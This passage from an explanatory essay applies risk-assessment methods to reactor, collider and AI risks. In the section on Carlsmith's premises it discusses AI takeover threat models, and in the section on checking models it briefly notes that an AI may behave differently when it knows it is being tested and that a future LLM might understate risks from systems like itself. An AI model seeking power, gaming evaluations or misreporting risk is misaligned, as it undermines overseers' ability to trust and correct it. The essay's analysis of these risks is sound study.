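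Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it also changes which improvements are worth making. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the probability of losing all backup power from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. With the shared cause, it cuts that probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Storing the fuel in separate tanks would reduce the risk more.

Two nuclear accidents show how ordinary such causes can be. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around electrical cables. Cables for several safety systems ran through the same space, and the fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami then flooded emergency generators and electrical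 equipment. Three reactors melted down, but an air-cooled generator that the water didn't reach kept two others safe.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network handles shared causes more flexibly than a tree. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow points from a variable to one it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the chemical works, a node for the shared cause would have arrows to both generators.

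Evidence about one event can then change the probabilities of its causes as well as its effects. Suppose a test shows that the first generator won't start. The second generator's chance of failure rises from 1% to almost 11%, because the first failure makes bad fuel more probable. An analyst who treated the generators as independent would have left it at 1%. If a mechanic then finds a snapped belt that fully explains the first failure, the second generator's chance of failure drops back to about 1%.

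This flexibility can require large tables that somebody has to fill in. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 1,024 rows. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied two American plants in detail. They drew event trees for mishaps such as broken pipes and lost power, then used fault trees and data on component failures to estimate how often each safety system would fail when needed.

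The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. The estimate was much higher than many engineers had assumed. The study also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers had focused on.

In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that the error bounds on the study's probabilities were "greatly understated", though the panel could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. Its reasons included thin data, weak statistics, and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures and human behaviour. The panel still thought the method sound, and urged the NRC to use it more and to study near misses. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement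 of the study's executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The study had stressed this kind of accident, in which human error makes a small leak worse.

The later record allows a rough check of the study's estimate. Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000, which is four times the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate were right, we would expect 0.75 accidents over that many reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. Counting each of the melted Fukushima reactors separately gives five core melts, or about 1 in 3,000, slightly above the study's upper bound. But those three meltdowns shared a cause, so they are not independent evidence.

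The comparison is also a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team had studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with quite different weaknesses. American commercial reactors have had one core melt of this kind in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the study's central estimate were right, the chance of at least one in that many reactor-years would be about 20%, so the American record is only weak evidence against that estimate. The worldwide record suggests that the estimate was several times too low for reactors in general, and it is consistent with the Lewis panel's complaint that the stated range was too narrow.

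### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known application of this kind of reasoning to AI takeover is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether a certain kind of AI system would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. His argument has six premises, and he estimates the probability of each one assuming that the earlier ones are true.

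| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
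| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is an event tree with only one branch followed to its end. Modest changes to the probabilities can greatly alter the result if they all run in the same direction. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the overall probability would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the six premises, so readers could not tell which of them accounted for the increase.

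Some critics think that breaking an event into steps itself biases the probability estimate downward, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the multiple-stage fallacy. They often cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, his chance of surviving all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

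Part of the problem is that people fail to condition each step properly on the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Similarly, if powerful AI systems have already escaped control and done a trillion dollars of damage, controlling them is probably hard, which should raise the probability of the next premise. People may also hesitate to write 95% or 99% for a step, and multiplying six estimates that are each slightly too low gives a result that is much too low. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which would be added through an OR gate.

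Carlsmith's defenders can reply that the multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The objection is to how people choose the numbers, and people also make the opposite mistake. They can find a vivid story about an AI takeover likely as a whole because they never ask whether each part would happen. Splitting the story into steps exposes the weak parts. An estimator can test for both errors by also estimating the total directly, merging some of the premises, or listing what would have to go right for humanity to keep control. If the answers differ widely, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

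Silver's miss is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Trump's victory favours a forecast of 20% over Silver's 2% by only 10 to 1. Still, the objection about conditioning is a good one. A long chain of separately estimated probabilities is a poor guide to the overall probability unless somebody has checked that each later estimate fully accounts for the earlier events having happened.

### Which average to use

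Carlsmith gave a single probability for each premise, but hardly anyone could defend 40% against 20% or 60%. In 2022 a health economist built that uncertainty into a similar chain for an essay contest. The chain left out the question of whether advanced AI would be built. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each question, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

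The chain gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI when the spread of answers was ignored, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%. More than half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

Multiplication produces this lopsided pattern because a low answer can shrink the product by a larger factor than a high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%. One very low answer can therefore make the product tiny, and no single high answer can offset it.

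The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. Whether it is the right summary depends on the question. Suppose an insurer covers 500 dams, 100 each of five types that look exactly alike, with failure chances of 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median is 2%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 2.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is 3.1%. About 73 dams will fail, which matches the ordinary mean of 14.6%, so an insurer who charged for a 2% or 3% risk would go bankrupt.

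The same holds for a single dam of unknown type. Its chance of failing is the ordinary mean of the failure rates for each type, weighted by how likely the dam is to be of that type. So anyone who took the 5,000 results as equally likely values for the level of AI risk should calculate expected loss from their ordinary mean, which was around 15%, roughly nine times the headline figure.

The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling the forecasts of several people who disagree, but then it makes more sense to pool each person's overall forecast. Combining an optimist's answer for one step with a pessimist's answer for the next may produce a forecast that nobody holds. It also removes any tendency for the same people to give high answers at every step, which would raise the ordinary mean.

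The essay was right that a single average leaves out important information. In the dam example, 60 of the 73 failures come from one type of dam, so it would be very useful to identify the dams of that type. In the survey, the answers that best separated low-risk from high-risk results concerned whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seek power. The economist therefore recommended more research on that question and less effort on the overall number.

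### Quantitative models of AI risk

Carlsmith's premises are broad, and no experiment could measure most of them. More recent risk models use smaller steps and mostly deal with people misusing AI, where some data exist. Classical PRA works when engineers can list the ways a system fails. That is still harder for AI than it was for reactors, because an AI system has many uses, in settings its developers don't control.

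Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues tried to make the search for hazards more systematic in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe it, an assessor works through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact. The assessor traces paths forwards from each feature to possible harms and backwards from each harm to its sources, and considers the system's incompetence as well as its competence. The result is a report card with broad risk bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, reports that the method calculates likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues warn that the search could produce an overwhelming number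 of scenarios.

Murray and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, begin their own method with a few chosen scenarios. For each one, they estimate how often somebody tries to cause the harm, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They multiply the three to get the expected harm per year. They first do this for a world without useful AI, then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could complete particular test tasks. A computer draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states.

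### One model from baseline to harm

One of the nine models concerns criminal groups that break into small and medium-sized firms, steal data, lock the firms' files and demand a ransom. In the baseline, 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if all nine steps succeed, so the model is an AND gate. The steps least likely to succeed include getting into the network (60%) and running hostile software there (50%), while later steps such as collecting data (90%) are easier. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success.

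That gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, and the mean payment is $550,000, which adds an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Multiplying the central values gives annual damage of about $104 million.

The number of groups comes from a chain of guesses. Murray and colleagues assumed 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and counted 200 of them as groups of the right size. They then kept the 40% that attack firms of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and lock data, and the 29% of those that enter through software flaws. They considered anywhere from 1 to 40 groups plausible. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

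Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They tied their estimates to two sets of tests: Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For this model alone, each expert made 50 estimates with ranges.

An invented example shows how these estimates combine to predict harm. Suppose AI raised the number of groups from 10 to 15, the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 75%, and the chance of running hostile software from 50% to 60%. The number of attempts and the probability of success would each rise by half. Annual damage would therefore rise from $104 million to about $234 million, although no single input rose by more than half.

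For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human experts with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, which answered in the roles of five different specialists. On the ransomware model, where both the experts and the LLM gave estimates, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and its estimate of the total increase in risk was also much lower.

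In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues suspect that this decrease is partly an artefact. In the LLM's estimates, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. They also modelled an AI that could complete every task in both sets of tests, and the estimated risk was significantly higher. AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so that case is probably the better guide now.

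Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They leave improvements in defence out of their models, which makes the risk look higher. They also assume that attackers can get round an AI's safeguards, and they treat each step as either a complete success or a complete failure. The models are more useful for comparing steps and showing experts where they disagree.

### A network for risk thresholds

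Many AI developers promise extra safeguards once a model passes some threshold of danger. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds usually depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and treat danger as either present or absent. They propose a Bayesian network whose final node gives a probability for each risk level: low, medium, high and intolerable.

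Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The nodes would include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI can choose and research victims, how much of the work it can automate, and how well defences keep up. Some evidence exists for such nodes. In one experiment they cite, an automated system got 54% of its targets to click a link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. Where data are scarce, an expert's estimate can count as a certain number of observations, like the beta priors in reliability testing.

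Jackson and colleagues offer the network as an illustration and do not propose a definitive threshold. They also accept that society has to decide how much risk is intolerable. Analysts could use the network to ask which change, in AI or in defences, would move the final probability most.

### Updating one step with a trial

A controlled trial can replace some of the guesswork about one step. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, 77 with access to AI models from mid-2025 and 76 with only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

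An assessor might include a node for the factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing such work, and start out thinking that no effect, a doubling and a tripling are equally likely. Nobody knows the success rate without AI exactly, so the assessor gives it a uniform prior. The results are then about 4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the chance, and about 15 times as likely as if it triples it. The three probabilities move from a third each to about 76%, 19% and 5%, and the expected factor falls from 2.0 to 1.3. If nothing else in the model changes, the estimated risk from novices falls by about a third.

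The trial is much less informative about small effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. It favours no effect over a 1.4-fold increase by less than 2 to 1. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, whose chances of success need a separate node. Most importantly, Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A sensible network would therefore include the model's capability as a variable, so that the trial updates the estimate strongly for mid-2025 systems and only weakly for later ones.

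### Checking the models

Flood insurers can compare their models with records of floods. At a workshop on AI risk modelling, 22 experts found no comparable records for catastrophes caused by AI, because the events have not happened and few near misses are well documented. Jackson and colleagues write in their account of the workshop that nobody can validate a model without outcomes to test it against, but the models are meant to help prevent those outcomes.

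Even the more ordinary data have serious gaps. Published estimates of the damage from cyberattacks vary widely, and incident reports often don't record whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work, investigators will also lose the baseline of attacks made without it. AI test scores measure only capabilities, the tests can become too easy, and an AI may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

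Many models also treat their parameters as independent, which the participants thought was rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing hostile software is probably good at hiding it too. For a defender this is a common-cause failure, because one improvement in AI weakens several barriers together. If AI raised the success rate of each of the nine ransomware steps by 5%, the attackers' overall success rate would rise by 55%. SaferAI's models account for part of this dependence by tying the steps to shared test scores. Modelling every dependence would be laborious, since a model with five parameters has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45.

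Workshop participants suggested several partial checks. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the answer, and focus on those. They can compare individual steps with trials before feeding the results into the model. They can also keep a list of assumptions and revise the model when one of them fails, for example after the release of a much more capable AI. None of these checks would reveal an error in the model as a whole or a missing branch. Many participants thought that estimates from models covering only selected scenarios should be treated as lower bounds on total risk.

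Replacing human experts with LLMs would make it cheaper to revise the estimates often, but it would also be circular, because LLMs would be assessing the risk from systems like themselves. A future LLM might even have a reason to understate that risk.

The participants also expected to need several models of each risk, built on different assumptions. Two models' estimates of annual damage may differ tenfold even though both models rank the same safeguard first. The shared ranking would help a government decide which safeguards to fund, but a regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release also needs to know how large the risk is.

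## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

An error in a risk analysis matters most when the analysis gives a very small probability. Suppose experts report that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that this is the chance of catastrophe given that the experts' argument is sound, and that seemingly flawless arguments turn out to have serious flaws far more often than one time in a billion.

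Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The experts' report gives only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose that this figure is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens is then just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure. If a catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. Even if the experts had concluded that a catastrophe was impossible, the total would still be one in a million.

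For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters. With the same two guesses, a calculated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%. Allowing for errors lowers the estimate here, but it nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion, because an estimate that small can hardly go any lower.

### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divided an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and a calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's theory of gravity, build a model with the positions and masses of the important bodies, and then calculate their paths. The theory need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. The chance that all three parts are good enough is

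P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation),

if mistakes in the calculation are independent of the other two. If each factor is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues chose the Castle Bravo nuclear test as their example of a failed model, but it later proved to be a poor example.

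Retractions offer one way to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but the rate estimated with a statistical model was 100 to 1,000 in 100,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of cases, even though lives depended on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

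The formula uses the rate at which carefully reviewed safety arguments contain an error that overturns their conclusion, and none of these rates measures exactly that. Many rounding errors change nothing important, and some serious errors never lead to a retraction, so one in a thousand is a rough guess. But in the example above, the true rate would have to be a thousand times lower for the second term to be as small as the first.

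### Strangelets and the first collider bounds

In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory that smashes gold nuclei together, might produce a strangelet. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged one might attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and eventually consume the Earth.

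In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it had to last long enough, the lumps had to be negatively charged, and the collider had to be able to make them. Physicists thought each of these unlikely. There was also evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

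In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in the lunar rock. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore looked at rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, they calculated that a RHIC collision had at most a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of producing a slow strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the annual risk was at most 2 in a billion, and they concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years.

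Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this did not follow. If the risk were at the limit, a run of 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Even the planned ten years would carry a risk of 2 in 100 million, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent thought the experiment would clearly not have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He calculated from British rules on radioactive waste that a consistent policy would require an annual risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵.

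The first version of the Brookhaven review said that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 over ten years left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed such reassurances and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined the calculation, but their weakest limit was still 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

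These figures are upper bounds, and Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero. The Moon's survival can only rule out risks large enough to have probably destroyed it. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that the reviewers had set their limits at the level where cosmic rays would make, on average, one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, an upper limit with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

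Ord and colleagues raised a different objection to the calculation by Dar and colleagues, which took about 30 steps. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The second term of the formula would then exceed the calculated limit unless the annual chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

They also cited an error that had apparently gone unnoticed for RHIC's first five years. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the safety case had not accounted for the fact that observers can exist only where planets have survived. Whether that counts as an error depends on the unresolved dispute about the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was less than 1 in 10¹² per year, about two thousand times lower than the earlier one, so the flaw, if there was one, had not hidden a danger.

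### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Concern about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, centred on microscopic black holes. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could make them. Standard physics predicts that they would vanish almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. Giddings and Mangano (2008) asked in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* what would happen if the prediction were wrong.

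Most such black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made similar ones on Earth, and any that kept their charge would have stopped inside the planet. The Earth's survival would then show that they were harmless. So a disaster would require stable black holes that somehow lost their charge, because neutral ones made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth while a few slow ones from the collider stayed inside it.

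Giddings and Mangano then assumed that this could happen and calculated how fast the black holes would grow. If the extra dimensions changed gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, growth would take longer than the Sun will last. If they changed it at distances above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dense burnt-out stars that can stop even neutral black holes, but astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a further check.

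The result depends on the collider's energy, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not give a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have not published one, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. No argument is reliable enough to support such a number. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the risk would be 1 in 10¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times larger than Mangano's upper bound.

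Ord and colleagues praised the paper's several lines of defence but wanted more work done before the machine started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without good reason.

### Several arguments and their shared flaws

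Adding an independent argument can reduce the second term, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, but making the calculation more precise can't. Suppose each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if no valid argument rules it out. With one argument, the second term is 1 in 100,000. With three independent arguments, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million, so the second term falls to one in a billion.

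Now suppose that one flaw in ten comes from a mistaken assumption that all three arguments share. Each argument still has a 1% chance of being flawed, but the chance that all three are flawed is

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

The second term rises to one in a million, a thousand times its value when the flaws are independent. A fourth argument that relied on the same assumption would hardly help, just as another backup generator would hardly help if it used the same contaminated fuel as the rest.

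Collider safety arguments share assumptions. Kent noted that the bounds from the Moon and the stars depend partly on theory, so a mistake about how strangelets behave could undermine both the theoretical case and the astronomical evidence. The white dwarf and neutron star arguments for the LHC both depend on cosmic rays producing enough black holes.

A connection between two arguments can also strengthen the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge through quantum effects closely related to those behind Hawking radiation. If physicists were wrong about those effects, the black holes might not evaporate, but they would probably keep their charge too. The Earth's survival would then again show that they were harmless. A disaster would require black holes that didn't evaporate but still lost their charge, and Giddings and Mangano found it very hard to think of a consistent theory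 in which that happened.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller met with a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons, and asked whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who was also there, recalled in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he did the calculation and found this "just incredibly unlikely".

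Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller analysis in a secret report in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. As Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the reaction could spread only if the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions based on the size of the nuclei. The losses still exceeded the gains, though by less at very high temperatures. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reaction and found that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed.

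The 1946 report mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, but it gave no figure for the probability of disaster. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The often-repeated figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. According to the passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck then wrote that calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Later writers often treat this threshold as the calculated risk, and Horgan's article gives it as one in *three million*, a ninth of the original figure.

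Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a number. When he asked Bethe about it through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Decades earlier, Bethe had said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thought Compton probably did give Buck the number, because he never publicly corrected him. The known physics gave no chance of ignition, so any risk of a few in a million could only have come from doubts about the physics or the calculation. Nobody appears to have put a number on those doubts.

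### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers' best guess for the yield was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb produced 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat; one of the fishermen died.

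The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium fuel. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but did not realise how much tritium fast neutrons would also produce from lithium-7, the more common isotope. Ord and colleagues gave this as their main example of a flawed model in a serious, high-stakes experiment.

Bates and Chadwick (2024) conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is wrong. It had seemed plausible because scientists knew little about the reaction in March 1954, and by July they had raised their estimate of how readily it occurred more than sixfold. But when Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, examined the test with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. Researchers at Livermore, the other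 main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own codes. The error may have been in the equations for how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure, but few records survive, and the real cause may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still good evidence that expert calculations can fail badly, since its yield was almost double the top of the predicted range. But the test doesn't establish which part of the calculation failed. Ord and colleagues' paper contained an error that went uncorrected for years, though its main argument still holds.

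Wiescher and Langanke point out that the atmospheric ignition report also left out a reaction, the one in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere's carbon, but this had no effect on whether the air could burn. The bomb's designers had needed an accurate prediction, so an error of a factor of two or three was serious. The ignition analysis only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and its pessimistic assumptions left some room for error. Such assumptions protect against badly estimated numbers, but may not protect against a process that nobody has considered.

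### If the safety argument is wrong

The weakest part of the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If a mathematician finds a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe, the bridge will probably still stand. Jaffe and colleagues made a similar point about RHIC. To dismiss the evidence from the Moon, a critic had to assume that strangelets formed only in collisions between gold nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, and at rest. These assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

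Bayes' theorem helps to clarify the missing number, P(X | not A). It is roughly the prior, the probability of disaster that a well-informed person would have given before reading the review. Suppose that reviewers clear every harmless experiment and mistakenly clear one dangerous experiment in a thousand. A favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1,000, so it cuts the odds of disaster by a factor of a thousand, however small a probability the reviewers calculate. Someone who gave each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster an independent 1% chance would start at 1 in 100 million and end at 1 in 100 billion.

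A flawed argument need not mean much danger, as critics of the formula say, but Ord and colleagues are right that a low value for P(X | not A) needs its own defence. In the strangelet case, that defence relies on the same physicists' judgement of the four conditions. If the reviewers want the experiment to go ahead, they may also judge a dangerous experiment safe more often than one time in a thousand.

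The probability that an argument is flawed and the probability of disaster if it is flawed have to use the same definition of "flawed". If the word covers every misprint and rounding error, most long arguments are flawed, but the chance of disaster given a flaw is tiny. If it covers only errors that overturn the conclusion, fewer arguments are flawed, but the chance of disaster given a flaw is higher. An analyst who combines the high error rate from the first definition with the higher chance of disaster from the second will greatly overestimate the risk.

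Another objection is that the formula would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is less help with a new experiment for which someone has proposed a far-fetched mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar worry about tiny probabilities in the case of AI, and answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

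With larger probabilities, the formula no longer shows whether to raise or lower an estimate. Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 5%, as Carlsmith's did in 2021, and has an even chance of being badly wrong. If the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall figure is 3%. If it would be 20%, the overall figure is 12.5%. The direction of the adjustment therefore depends on someone's judgment of the risk made without relying on that argument.

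Ord and colleagues also considered that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that it was, and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would rise to about one in ten million. To make flaws less likely, they recommended that others repeat the calculations independently, that analysts test their models' predictions against smaller, more common accidents, and that a separate "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

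## Allowing for hazards nobody has thought of

A risk analysis can assess every hazard on its list correctly and still miss the one that causes the accident. Analysts cannot directly estimate the risk from an unknown hazard, but they can decide how much probability to reserve for such hazards, look for evidence of how incomplete their list is, and try to extend it.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability only among the hypotheses an analyst has listed, so a missing hypothesis in effect has a prior of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate this with a food inspector. She assumes that 1% of dishes contain salmonella in a kitchen that takes proper precautions and 20% in one that does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of that result is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000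 for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, the odds are now more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless.

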